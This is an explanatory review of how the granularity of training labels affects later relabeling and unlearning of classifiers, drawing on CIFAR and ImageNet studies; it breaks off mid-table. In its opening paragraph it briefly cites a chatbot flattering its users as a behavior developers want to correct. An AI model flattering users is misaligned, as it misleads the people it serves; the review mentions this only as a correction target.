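# How the granularity of training objectives limits later correction of model behavior

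## What are coarse training objectives, and what counts as correcting a model later?

Developers train a machine learning model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to chosen targets. The targets and the rule that measures closeness make up the training objective. Once a model is in use, its developers often find one behavior they want to change, such as an image classifier mislabeling one kind of picture or a chatbot flattering its users. They then try to change that behavior without changing anything else. How well this works may depend on how detailed they made the original training targets.

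A small classifier can show the problem. CIFAR-100 is a collection of labeled photographs published by the computer scientist Krizhevsky. According to the catalog of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, each picture has a "fine" label for one of 100 classes and a "coarse" label for one of 20 superclasses, and each class has 500 training pictures and 100 test pictures. The superclass "people" contains the subclasses baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Subclasses in the same superclass, such as "boy" and "girl", are siblings. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on only the coarse labels, so it learns to answer "people" for both boys and girls. Later, the developer has to treat the two differently because a new filing rule moves girls to another category, or because a deletion request covers the pictures of girls. In both cases, boys must stay in "people".

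A label is the answer that the developer attaches to an example. The loss measures how far the model's output is from that answer. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a picture of a girl is labeled "people" and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9 it is 0.11. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss.

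*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) describes a classifier in two parts. A backbone turns the picture x into a list of numbers f(x), called its features, which are the classifier's internal representation of the picture. A final layer, called the head, uses them to compute one score per category, z(x) = Wf(x) + b, and the highest score determines the predicted category. With coarse labels, the loss for a girl and the loss for a boy are both −log p(people), so telling them apart does not directly lower or raise the loss. Two classifiers can therefore reach the same coarse loss when one has boys and girls far apart in its features and the other has them very close together, and the formula does not determine which kind training produces.

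### Granularity in labels, rewards and prediction

Objective granularity means how finely the training target distinguishes between inputs or behaviors. A coarse target merges distinguishable cases that a finer target would keep apart. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) measure the granularity of class labels by the number of classes. This count can mislead. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) points out that labels assigned at random do not form a meaningful hierarchy, because no consistent features separate them. Randomly dividing "people" into a thousand subclasses, for example, would give a high count but would not distinguish boys from girls. It is therefore safer to call a target fine or coarse with respect to a particular distinction.

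Many behaviors have no single correct label. For these, developers often use a reward model to score outputs and train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that score well. A coarse reward model gives each response one overall score. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) introduced an alternative for text that uses a separate reward model for each category of error and assigns scores at many points along the response. A more recent format is the rubric, a list of criteria such as correctness and safety. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum, r = Σ wₖsₖ, where sₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. They note that criteria can apply to single tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads and writes), reasoning steps, whole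 responses or items on a checklist.

A rubric scores a response on several criteria, but adding those scores into one reward can discard much of the detail. If correctness, completeness and politeness are worth one point each, a rude answer that is correct and complete scores 2, and so does a polite, correct answer that leaves something out. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, in which different patterns of verdicts can receive the same reward. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 would give each of the eight possible patterns its own total. Even so, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), the training algorithm receives only the total and applies one value derived from it to every token of the response. An objective can therefore be coarse by the time it updates the model's weights, even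 when the judge scores each criterion separately. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also tests a variant that combines the criteria earlier, in which the judge reads all of them and gives a single overall score.

Text prediction is harder to classify as coarse or fine. *Steering by Influence* (2026) gives a language model's basic objective as a cross-entropy loss summed over all tokens, −Σ log p(tⱼ | t₍<ⱼ₎), so the target at each position is the token that actually came next. This is about as fine as a target for wording can be, but no term in the sum represents a behavior such as flattery or giving medical advice. Diffusion image generators, which learn to remove noise from pictures, have a similarly mixed objective. Their target has a value for every point of the image, but the accompanying caption may be "a child" for both boys and girls.

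### Two other kinds of granularity

The granularity of the training data is separate from that of the objective. The 2,500 training pictures of people show boys and girls whichever labels the developer uses. A clean test of objective granularity keeps the same pictures and changes only the labels, as Hong and colleagues do in their theory. If one model also sees more pictures, or more varied ones, any difference between the models could come from the data.

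The correction signal, the examples or instructions that specify the change, can also be broad or narrow. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2024) separates this signal from the objective. In each of the paper's four cases, the developer provides pictures labeled "boy" and "girl" and asks the model to forget something.

| Case | Model's training labels | What it should forget |
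|---|---|---|
| All matched | Classes | Boy and girl |
| Target mismatch | Classes | People |
| Model mismatch | Superclasses | Boy and girl |
| Data mismatch | Superclasses | People |

A model mismatch occurs when a model trained on a coarse objective later needs a finer correction, such as when a classifier that learned only "people" must forget girls. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (Chakrabarti and Baranwal, 2026) studies this situation and uses subclass labels only to select the pictures to forget. Someone must therefore have those labels when the correction is made. A developer without them has trouble specifying what to forget, even if the model separates boys and girls perfectly.

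### Kinds of correction and what they leave in the weights

A correction is any change made after training to alter one behavior without altering the others. Correction methods differ considerably in what remains in the model afterward.

Relabeling moves a concept from one answer to another. In Ropinski and Kranz's version, the request includes a few support images with the new answer and a set of reference images whose answers must not change. The simplest edit changes only the head, so the backbone computes the same features as before. To move girls from "people" to a new category, the edit picks a direction d in feature space along which girls differ from the other pictures, adds a multiple βd to the new category's weights, and subtracts it from those of "people". The counterpart for language models is model editing. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun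 and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of editing a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, which should also hold for paraphrases of that statement. The edit overwrites an association, but other effects of the original training data can remain in the weights.

Unlearning aims at removal: it is a correction meant to take the influence of chosen data or knowledge out of a trained model. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should go, and the retain set holds those on which behavior must stay the same. The usual standard is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set, although such a model may still call a girl "people" after learning from boys and women. Because training involves chance, the formal definition compares probabilities. For every set R of possible weights,

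P(unlearned model in R) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in R) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. With ε and δ at zero, the two procedures produce the same distribution of models.

Common methods approach this by raising the loss on the forget set, training on random labels for it, or continuing to train on the retain set alone. All of them change the weights, but none guarantees that the old influence is gone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that language-model research overuses the word "unlearning", and they want to reserve it for methods that aim to match the retrained reference. They class much of the rest as suppression, refusal or editing, and warn that a little further training can bring suppressed knowledge back. Triantafillou and colleagues instead distinguish "untraining" from "unlearning". If the forget set holds 20 of the 500 pictures of girls, untraining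 removes only what those 20 contributed, which may be close to nothing, while unlearning removes the whole concept that the 20 are samples of. The two coincide when the forget set contains all 500.

Concept erasure has a similar aim for a concept such as an artist's style, but a different test of success. Some methods remove the concept from the model's internal features, but may guarantee only that a restricted type of classifier, such as a linear one, can no longer detect it. For image generators, researchers mostly check the generated images. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) covers three mechanisms: computing new weights directly from a formula, training the model further to reach new weights, and changing the prompt's numerical representation while the model runs, which leaves the weights unchanged.

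Steering adds to or removes from a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input, and leaves the weights unchanged. *RASteer* (2026) describes such edits as reversible, which follows from the weights being unchanged. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) criticizes them for slowing the model down and being highly sensitive to the choice of settings. Chakrabarti and Baranwal instead alter the picture before the classifier receives it, and call the result "functional forgetting". A related property, steerability, is how far instructions, examples or settings can adjust a trained model's behavior without retraining.

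Further training on new examples can change any weight, but it starts from what the model has already learned and may leave much of that in place. Full retraining discards the old weights. It is the most expensive correction and the only one that lets the developer train on a different objective from the start.

### Success, side effect and net score

Ropinski and Kranz score a relabeling with three numbers. Success is the share of test pictures of the concept that get the new answer. The side effect is the share of all other test pictures whose answer changes. The net score is success minus side effect.

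As an invented example, suppose the developer moves "girl" out of "people", and the model's answer changes as intended on 80 of the 100 test pictures of girls, so success is 0.80. The model's answer also changes on 396 of the 9,900 other test pictures, so the side effect is 0.04 and the net score is 0.76. But the sibling classes (boys, babies, men and women) have only 400 test pictures in total. If all 396 changes fell among them, the edit would have changed the model's answers on 99% of the sibling pictures, and a net score computed on siblings alone would be −0.19. An average over all the other pictures can therefore hide the damage that coarse objectives are supposed to cause. Chakrabarti and Baranwal avoid this problem by scoring the siblings separately.

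### Three claims in one

The idea that coarse targets limit later correction is a chain of three claims:

1. A coarse target merges fine distinctions inside the model.
2. Merged distinctions make corrections spill over onto siblings.
3. A finer target would have prevented this.

Researchers can test for merging without correcting the model by checking whether a simple second classifier can tell boys from girls using the features of the finished "people" classifier. The extreme form of merging would be neural collapse, the tendency of a fully trained classifier to map all examples with one label to nearly the same internal point. But merging need not happen. The classifier may use different visual cues to recognize girls and men as people, and its features may keep the difference even though the labels don't distinguish between them.

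Merging leads to spill-over because an edit of the head along d shifts a picture's scores in proportion to the overlap of d with f(x). If that overlap is 1 for girls and 0 for boys, an edit with β = 2 moves the girls' scores by 2 and leaves the boys' scores unchanged. If the overlaps are 0.5 and 0.4, moving the girls' scores by 2 takes β = 4, which also moves the boys' scores by 1.6. If the features are identical, no change to the head can separate the two groups. A correction can avoid this problem by changing something other than the head, for instance by retraining earlier layers until the features differ, or by putting a separate detector for girls in front of the classifier. Spill-over can also occur without a coarse target. Entanglement, the sharing of internal features by two concepts so that changing one changes the other, may arise simply because boys and girls look alike.

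Whether a finer target would have helped is the hardest of the three to test, because it concerns a model that the developer did not train. The comparison needs two models with the same pictures and architecture, one trained with 20 labels and one with 100, and the same correction applied to both. Even this comparison can mislead, because a classifier that answers "girl" needs no edit for a new filing rule; the developer changes one line in the table that assigns classes to categories. This is an advantage of fine labels, but it comes from the list of possible answers and isn't evidence about the model's internal features. A finer target also helps only if its labels make the distinction that the later correction needs. The five subclasses of "people" separate boys from girls, but they would do little for a developer who later has to single out people wearing glasses.

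## Does a model trained on broad labels still represent the finer categories?

The first claim in the chain is that a classifier trained only on the label "people" should end up with nearly the same features for boys and girls. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this, and at least one loss function largely produces it in practice. But some classifiers still separate subclasses that their labels did not distinguish, sometimes almost perfectly. How well they do so seems to depend largely on how different the subclasses look.

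### Neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues, who described neural collapse in 2020, found that it sets in when training continues after a classifier already labels every training picture correctly. It was a surprise because a classifier does not need it. Low error requires only that pictures with different labels fall on different sides of a boundary. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, give the usual measure, which compares two kinds of variance:

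NC₁ = (1/C) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺).

C is the number of labels. Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the average scatter of pictures around the mean of their own label. Σ_B is the between-class covariance, the scatter of the label means around the overall mean. The ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, and multiplying by it is the matrix counterpart of division. With a single feature, the trace is the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance. As training continues, NC₁ falls toward zero and the label means spread out until they are equally far from one another.

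Most of the theory behind this treats the features of each training picture as numbers that training can set freely, so the loss depends only on the labels and not on the picture itself. If pictures of a boy and a girl share the label "people", the best solution puts both at the same point. Under this theory, a classifier trained on 20 coarse labels should end up with 20 points and no trace of the 100 finer classes.

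However, an NC₁ near zero does not prove that the model has lost the finer categories. Suppose a classifier has two labels, "people" and "trees", and a single feature, whose mean is 1 for people and −1 for trees. The feature is 1.1 for girls and 0.9 for boys, and −1.1 and −0.9 for two kinds of tree. The within-class variance is 0.01, the between-class variance is 1, and NC₁ is 0.005. By this measure the classes have almost collapsed, but a threshold at 1 still separates every girl from every boy. How well two subclasses can be separated depends on the gap between them relative to the scatter inside each, which NC₁ does not measure. NC₁ is also usually measured on the training images, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier papers that disagree about whether collapse carries over to new ones.

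### Why a network may never learn the rarer features

Hong and colleagues argue instead that the network hardly learns the fine distinctions. They model a picture as a set of patches. Some patches contain a feature common to the whole superclass, about as many contain a feature of the subclass, and the rest are noise. If the superclasses are cats and dogs, the common feature could be the shape of the ears and the subclass feature the markings of one breed. An easy picture has both features. In a hard picture, such as a close-up of a cat's fur, noise replaces the common feature and there are faint traces of the other superclass, so only the subclass feature indicates the correct label.

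They then analyze a two-layer network that trains on easy pictures only, with cross-entropy loss, and prove two theorems about how well it classifies new pictures into the two superclasses. The statements hold as the dimension d of the patches grows:

- With coarse labels, the error on easy pictures tends to zero, but the error on hard pictures stays above some fixed level for as long as anyone could practically train. This requires the number of subclasses per superclass, k, to be at least of the order of a power of log d.
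- With fine labels, the error tends to zero on both easy and hard pictures, as long as k is at most d^0.4.

The proof tracks individual neurons during training. The random initial weights make a few neurons sensitive to each feature, and the network at first responds about equally strongly to common and subclass features. But each subclass feature appears in only one of the k subclasses, so its neurons grow about k times more slowly than those for the common feature. Once the common feature is enough to classify the training pictures, the loss is close to zero and the neurons grow little further. The response to the common feature ends up on the order of log d, and the response to a subclass feature at no more than about (log d)/k, which tends to zero. With fine labels, the network learns to identify each subclass separately, and both features appear equally often within a subclass, so their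 neurons grow at similar speeds.

This mechanism greatly weakens the response to a subclass feature only when there are many subclasses. With k = 100, the response would be about a hundredth of the response to the feature the subclasses share. With the five subclasses of "people", it would be about a fifth. Hong and colleagues also say that training on easy pictures alone exaggerates the effect. Their theorems are about errors on the coarse task, so they don't establish whether the subclass could be read out. A second classifier can amplify a weak response if the noise around it is weaker still.

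An experiment in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, an earlier version of this work, fits the theory. The researchers trained vision transformers on ImageNet-21k, a large photo collection, each with labels from a different level of one hierarchy. They then trained each one further on the 1,000 classes of the smaller ImageNet-1k.

| Number of labels in the first stage | Accuracy on 1,000 classes after the second stage |
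|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |

A network trained only on ImageNet-1k, without the larger collection, reached 77.91%, so a first stage on about ten times as many pictures did not help when it used 519 labels or fewer. The first-stage pictures were the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the labels. The table measures how good a starting point each set of labels gave, which is related to what the features contained but not the same. The second stage changed all the weights and supplied plenty of examples of every class, so a network could have learned a distinction then that it lacked before.

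Finer labels also stop helping at some point. Hong and colleagues trained networks on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and tested them on its 11 superclasses. The error fell as the training labels divided the superclasses more finely, up to about 1,000 subclasses, and then rose. Giving every picture its own label produced a very high error, presumably because the network had to rely on trivial differences between pictures.

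### A loss that pulls siblings together

Cross-entropy with coarse labels doesn't directly reward a classifier for telling boys from girls, but supervised contrastive learning discourages it from doing so. This method trains the features directly, with a loss that falls when pictures with the same label have similar features and pictures with different labels have dissimilar ones. If boys and girls are both labeled "people", the loss pushes their features to be more similar. When this makes the subclasses indistinguishable, researchers call it class collapse.

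In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied when class collapse happens. Their theory assumes a linear model and examples that each combine a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), an irrelevant feature such as the background, and noise. They call class collapse exact when no linear classifier that uses the model's features can predict the subclass of new examples better than chance.

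Every solution that minimizes the loss puts all the training examples of a class at the same point. Xue and colleagues prove that some of these solutions still separate the subclasses of new examples almost perfectly. However, the solution with the smallest weights does not represent the subclass feature. Whether a model separates the subclasses of new examples therefore depends on which of these solutions training finds. Xue and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends toward simple solutions and therefore finds one that collapses the subclasses.

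Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-100 with the 20 superclass labels and a supervised contrastive loss. During training, they repeatedly tested how well a linear classifier could identify the 100 subclasses from the network's features. Accuracy rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the training images), reaching around 80% for some subclasses. It then fell, while accuracy on the superclasses did not. The network had learned the finer categories without labels for them and then lost them. For a linear model, the researchers prove that the initial learning of subclasses occurs if the subclass feature has a large enough average value across the data.

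By the end, subclass accuracy was 26%, compared with the 1% expected from guessing among all 100 classes. This is still a poor result, because a classifier that always identified the superclass correctly and guessed among its five subclasses would get 20%. Adding an unsupervised contrastive loss, which matches only altered copies of the same picture, raised subclass accuracy to 41%.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, object that Xue and colleagues analyze a version of the loss that is rare in practice. They work with the more common version and mix it with a self-supervised loss, (1 − α)L_sup + αL_self. For m classes with n examples each, they prove that the best features always have the same simple geometry, in which the similarity of any two examples from one class is

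1 − δ² · mn/(mn − 1).

The number δ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the loss settings. At δ = 0 the class collapses to a point, and at δ = 1 all examples are equally far apart regardless of class.

The formula gives the same similarity for every pair of pictures in a class, so a picture of a girl is no closer to one of another girl than to one of a boy. Preventing collapse in this sense keeps individual pictures apart but does not group them into subclasses. Like the theory of neural collapse, this result assumes that features can take any values, regardless of what the pictures show. If a mixed loss does keep girls together, as the rise from 26% to 41% suggests, it is probably because the network processes pictures of girls similarly.

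### Ten classes recovered from five labels

The strongest evidence that finer categories do not merge comes from Yang and colleagues. They paired the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to make five coarse labels, then trained a ResNet-18 on these labels with standard methods until it made no errors on the training images. NC₁, which measures variation within classes relative to variation between them, fell as the theory of neural collapse predicts, and the features formed five tight clusters.

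The researchers then tried to recover the ten classes from the features. They first compressed the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a plotting method that tries to keep neighboring points close together, and used a standard clustering algorithm to split the pictures under each coarse label into two groups. They then trained a linear classifier on the original, uncompressed features to predict these ten groups and tested it on new pictures. It identified the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy, about as high as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The procedure used the fine labels only to set the number of groups and, at the end, to match the groups to class names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

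The structure inside the clusters was still there after 1,000 epochs. It had appeared early, when the features grouped by the original ten classes before they grouped by the five labels. Yang and colleagues and Xue and colleagues both find that the natural groups in the pictures shape the features before the labels do, but they differ on what happens afterward.

Yang and colleagues also prove a small version of the result. They consider a network with one hidden layer and data in four well-separated clusters, with two clusters per label. After training, two examples from the same cluster have much more similar features than two examples from different clusters with the same label. This is consistent with the theorems of Hong and colleagues, which apply only when each label has many subclasses.

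The result does not hold for every network. A DenseNet-121 behaved like the ResNet, but a VGG-18, an older design, showed no visible difference between the paired classes at any stage of training. Yang and colleagues could not explain why. The structure was also clearer at some settings of the learning rate and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, than at others. A developer would therefore have to test whether a given classifier represents its subclasses separately.

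### Siblings that look alike

The experiment paired airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. Unlike these pairs, real superclasses usually group things that resemble each other, so the 93% is less reassuring than it looks.

The odd pairs also required the network to tell similar classes apart. Dogs and cats had different coarse labels, as did airplanes and ships, and the network had to distinguish each of the ten classes from all the others except its partner. A network that can recognize dogs among other animals and airplanes among other vehicles has nearly everything it needs to separate a dog from an airplane, even though the two shared a label. With a natural pair such as cat and dog, the network might never have needed to learn the features that separate them.

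Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026) call this difference "boundary redundancy" in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*. Redundancy is high when the boundaries between fine classes are mostly unnecessary for the coarse task. For example, the boundary between cats and dogs is unnecessary for separating cats and dogs from cars and trucks, but essential for separating cats and trucks from dogs and cars.

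They trained small networks on either the fine or the coarse labels and compared their accuracy on the coarse task. Fine labels consistently helped when redundancy was low, helped only with few training pictures when it was intermediate, and never helped when it was high. Across four image collections, fine labels tended to help when the network had many weights relative to the number of pictures. With more data or a smaller network, coarse labels were often better, apparently because the harder task of separating all the fine classes interfered with training. Outside the assumptions of Hong and colleagues' theorem, then, fine labels can make a classifier slightly worse at its coarse task.

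Pirovano and colleagues measured accuracy and did not check whether the coarse networks represented the subclasses, so their study is only indirect evidence about merging. It does suggest looking for merging in natural hierarchies. These tend to have high redundancy, so a network can learn the coarse classes without learning the features that separate siblings. When redundancy is low, even a coarse target forces the network to learn those features.

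Yang and colleagues looked at one natural hierarchy. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100 and plotted the features of two of them. In the first group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the invertebrates, crabs and lobsters were mixed, and the other three subclasses were more distinct. When the researchers instead grouped the 100 classes into superclasses at random, the subclasses separated much better. In simulated data too, the closer together two clusters with the same label started out, the less their features differed after training.

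These plots are the most relevant evidence for boys and girls, since the difference between them is presumably closer, for a network, to that between crabs and lobsters than to that between airplanes and dogs. But the evidence is weak, because a two-dimensional plot can hide a difference that exists in the full set of features, and Yang and colleagues give no readout accuracy for the official superclasses. The 26% that Xue and colleagues report does come from natural superclasses, but their loss pulls siblings together. Because the two experiments differ in both the loss and the similarity of the siblings, comparing them cannot show which of the two factors did more damage. Training a linear classifier on the features of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, and scoring it separately for each superclass, would help settle this with little extra work.

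### Very broad labels can still give rich features

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, found that a network trained with only a handful of labels learns something other than a cruder version of what a network trained with 1,000 labels learns. They trained networks on about a million ImageNet pictures, using sets of 2 to 64 labels, and compared them with networks of the same design trained on the usual 1,000. To make the coarse labels, they took the features of an existing network, found the directions along which the pictures varied most, and split the pictures in half along each, so that three splits give eight labels.

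They then compared the networks with brains and with human judgment. For every pair of pictures, they calculated how different a network's features were, and checked whether the pairs ranked in the same order in recordings from human and macaque visual cortex. In the higher visual areas, networks trained on as few as eight labels agreed with the recordings as well as the 1,000-label network did, or better. They also compared the networks with 4.7 million choices in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. For 82% of the 1,854 kinds of object, the eight-label network agreed with people better than the 1,000-label network did.

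So coarse training does not always produce poor features, but this is not evidence that a network still separates fine categories that share a broad label. People group objects strongly into broad categories such as animals, food and vehicles, and a network that learns these groups will agree with them on most pairs. The score for lobsters compares them with every other kind of object, not just crabs, so a network could score well while confusing the two. Mehta and Bonner also used whichever layer of each network matched best, while neural collapse concerns the last layer. They write that recognizing fine categories takes more learning than a few broad distinctions can provide.

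A second test, by Mehta and Bonner, is a little closer to a readout because it predicted human brain responses from weighted combinations of a network's features. Networks trained on eight labels predicted the responses nearly as well as the 1,000-label network, and networks trained on 32 labels matched it. Since the brain responds differently to different pictures, the coarse networks must have kept a good deal of information that their labels did not require, though not necessarily the information that separates a particular pair of finer categories under the same broad label.

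The choice of labels mattered as well as their number. Networks trained on labels based on the pictures' raw colors and brightness matched the higher visual areas worse than untrained networks did. Networks trained on labels from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of words, needed 57 classes to match visual cortex better than the 1,000-label network did.

### Reading out a distinction is not the same as editing it

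On this evidence, a model is most likely to keep the distinctions between finer categories under the same label when those categories look different or when the broad task needs the features that separate them. It is most likely to lose them when the categories are similar and the loss pulls their representations together. An ordinary classifier with natural superclasses falls between these cases and is probably what developers encounter most often, but the evidence for it is limited to a few plots.

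Where the finer structure survives, most of these experiments show only that someone can read it out. That is already very useful for relabeling, because a linear readout has the same form as one row of the classifier's head. A developer can therefore add a readout that detects girls to the head as a new category, though any mistakes the readout makes will carry over to the edited classifier.

The difficulty is finding the right weights. Yang and colleagues trained their readout on the whole training set, while a developer making a quick correction may have only a few pictures of girls. In the earlier example, girls sat at 1.1 and boys at 0.9. Raising the new category's score by 2 for girls and by 0 for boys takes a weight of 10 and an offset of −9. This works if the positions are exact, but the weight also magnifies random variation tenfold, and a small error in the estimated positions can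 push boys' scores over the threshold. Apparent collapse can therefore make an edit fragile even when a well-trained readout is nearly perfect.

For unlearning, a successful readout shows that the features still carry information specific to girls, which gives a developer with a deletion request a sign of how much there is to remove. But it doesn't show which weights produce those features or whether the model also uses those weights for boys. Two subclasses can be perfectly separable in the last layer and still depend on the same earlier layers, so that changing those layers for one disturbs the other. Conversely, crabs and lobsters that overlap in the last layer may be easy to separate in an earlier one, and a correction that changes the earlier layer could still treat them differently.

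## Is a subcategory harder to remove when the model was trained on the broader category?

Even when a "people" classifier represents boys and girls differently in its features, an edit meant to move only girls to a new category can also move some boys. Suppose the average girl and the average boy are a distance d apart, and the pictures in each group are normally distributed around their average with standard deviation s. The edit draws a boundary between the groups. If the boundary is exactly halfway between the averages, the edit misclassifies a fraction Φ(−d/(2s)) of each group, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It wrongly moves 2% of the boys when d/s = 4, 16% when d/s = 2, and 31% when d/s = 1.

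The error depends only on d/s, so it stays the same if coarse training shrinks d and s by the same factor. But a smaller d still requires a larger edit, as in the earlier example.

This calculation assumes an edit that targets the difference between the groups. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, instead raises the loss on the pictures of girls. In the classifier's head, each step subtracts a multiple of the girls' features from the weights for "people", so each child's score falls in proportion to how much that child's features overlap with the girls' features. With girls at 1.1 and boys at 0.9 on a single feature, a boy's score falls 82% as far as a girl's, regardless of the scatter s. Gradient ascent can therefore ruin the classifier's performance on both groups even when a boundary would separate them perfectly.

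In a classifier trained on fine labels, the same step lowers the score for "girl", and the classifier doesn't need a high "girl" score to label a picture of a boy correctly. That alone should make removal safer, regardless of which features the classifier has learned.

### Four ways to forget boys and girls

Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, once with the ordinary classes and once with superclasses. They then applied the same unlearning methods to the same pictures, which in CIFAR-100 were those of boys and girls. CIFAR-10 has no official superclasses, so they paired its classes themselves and removed automobiles, which shared a label with trucks. They tested each of the four matches and mismatches described earlier.

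They scored each result on four percentages: accuracy on the target, accuracy on the retained training pictures, accuracy on new pictures, and the share of target pictures that a membership test takes for pictures the model never saw. The "gap" is the average distance from the retrained reference over the four. These are the gaps on CIFAR-100, averaged over several runs, in percentage points:

| Case | Gradient ascent | Further training on the other pictures | TARF |
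|---|---|---|---|
| All matched | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Target mismatch (class labels, remove all people) | 9.0 | 28.9 | 0.4 |
| Model mismatch (superclass labels, remove boys and girls) | 39.2 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Data mismatch (superclass labels, remove all people) | 2.8 | 43.3 | 1.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap for gradient ascent rises from 2.7 points when everything matches to 45.4 under model mismatch.

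Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call representation gravity. When a developer raises the loss on the forget set, the loss on other pictures changes too, and they measure this change for each picture as |loss before − loss after|. The change is larger for pictures whose features are closer to the center of the forget set. In the network trained on superclasses, the features of all the people lie close together, so raising the loss on boys and girls also changes the loss on men, women and babies. Zhu and colleagues state this as two propositions but support them with plots of the networks during unlearning. The idea is plausible, but in each proposition they claim only that some constant bounds the effect, which isn't enough to predict how large the damage will be.

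TARF, short for "target-aware forgetting", is their own method, and it first exploits this gravity and then works against it. Its loss has two terms:

L = k(t) · (−average loss on the forget set) + average of τ(x) · loss(x) over the remaining pictures.

At first only the ascent term is active, and the method records which other classes lose accuracy along with the forget set. If the developer wants to remove all people but has supplied only boys and girls, this step should find the men, women and babies. TARF sets τ to zero for them so that later training does not bring them back. The method needs the number of classes to look for in advance, and it fails for some superclasses, such as "fish" and "aquatic mammals", whose members look too much like each other. Next, TARF combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retained pictures, which pushes the two sets apart. The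 factor k(t) shrinks over time until only ordinary training remains.

Removing boys and girls from the superclass network doesn't require finding any further classes, so it depends mostly on the joint training. Zhu and colleagues stopped the gradient at different layers and found that the separation happens mainly in the deeper ones. Separation was also easier in larger networks. In single runs, TARF ended 4.9 points from the reference with a VGG-19, 2.9 with a ResNet-18 and 2.1 with a WideResNet.

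### What the gap measures

Little of the average gap of 39 points reflects damage to the sibling subcategories. The retrained reference was trained without pictures of boys or girls, yet it still classifies 88% of them as "people", compared with 8% after gradient ascent. This 80-point difference and a 72-point difference on the membership test account for 97% of the gap. Accuracy differs by only 3.6 points on retained pictures and 1.4 on new ones.

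After gradient ascent, both networks rarely classified the forgotten pictures correctly. With class labels, this matched the reference, because a network trained without examples of "girl" does not learn to output that label. With superclass labels, accuracy on the forgotten pictures fell 80 points below the reference. On CIFAR-10, the two measures of forgetting make up 85% of the gap, and retained accuracy is 13 points below the reference.

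The gap is also small for methods that do very little. Further training on the other pictures leaves 95% of the boys and girls under "people", but its result is within about 6 points of the reference. TARF comes closest to the reference and still leaves 85% of them under "people". A developer who wanted to remove girls from "people" would consider both methods failures.

Under a coarse label, the right standard for forgetting depends on why the developer wants the model to forget. For a deletion request, the developer needs to check whether the deleted pictures still influence the model. The answer "people" is not evidence that they do, because the model can learn that answer from pictures of men and women. A model retrained without the pictures of girls is therefore a sensible standard. It is the wrong standard for a new filing rule, because the developer wants an answer that the retrained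 model would not give.

How much this matters varies widely between subclasses. In *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a reference model without one subclass and measured how often it still gave that subclass its old superclass label. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*.

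| Subclass left out | Some of its siblings | Still given the old label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | Lawn-mower, streetcar, tank | 3% | Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
| Aquarium fish | Flatfish, ray, shark | 38% | Cheng, Li and colleagues |
| Dog | Other mammals | 63% | Cheng, Li and colleagues |
| Sea | Cloud, mountain, plain | 81% | Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
| Boy and girl | Baby, man, woman | 88% | Zhu and colleagues |
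| Automobile | Truck | 88% | Zhu and colleagues |

A network trained without rockets has no reason to put them in the same category as lawn-mowers, because the two look nothing alike. Girls look like women, so a network trained without girls still gives them the label it learned for women. The subclasses that are hardest to remove cleanly are therefore probably those where the original model's behavior needs to change least to match that of the retrained reference model.

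### Siblings in the two kinds of model

The small loss of retained accuracy on CIFAR-100 is an average over 98 classes, and it could hide almost any damage to babies, men and women. Zhu and colleagues do not report these three classes separately, but their averages are enough to work them out. After gradient ascent on the superclass network, accuracy is 8.06% on boys and girls and 6.98% on all five classes of people. The other three must therefore average (5 × 6.98 − 2 × 8.06)/3, or about 6%. The same calculation works for the other networks:

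| Siblings still classified correctly after gradient ascent | Trained on classes | Trained on superclasses |
|---|---|---|
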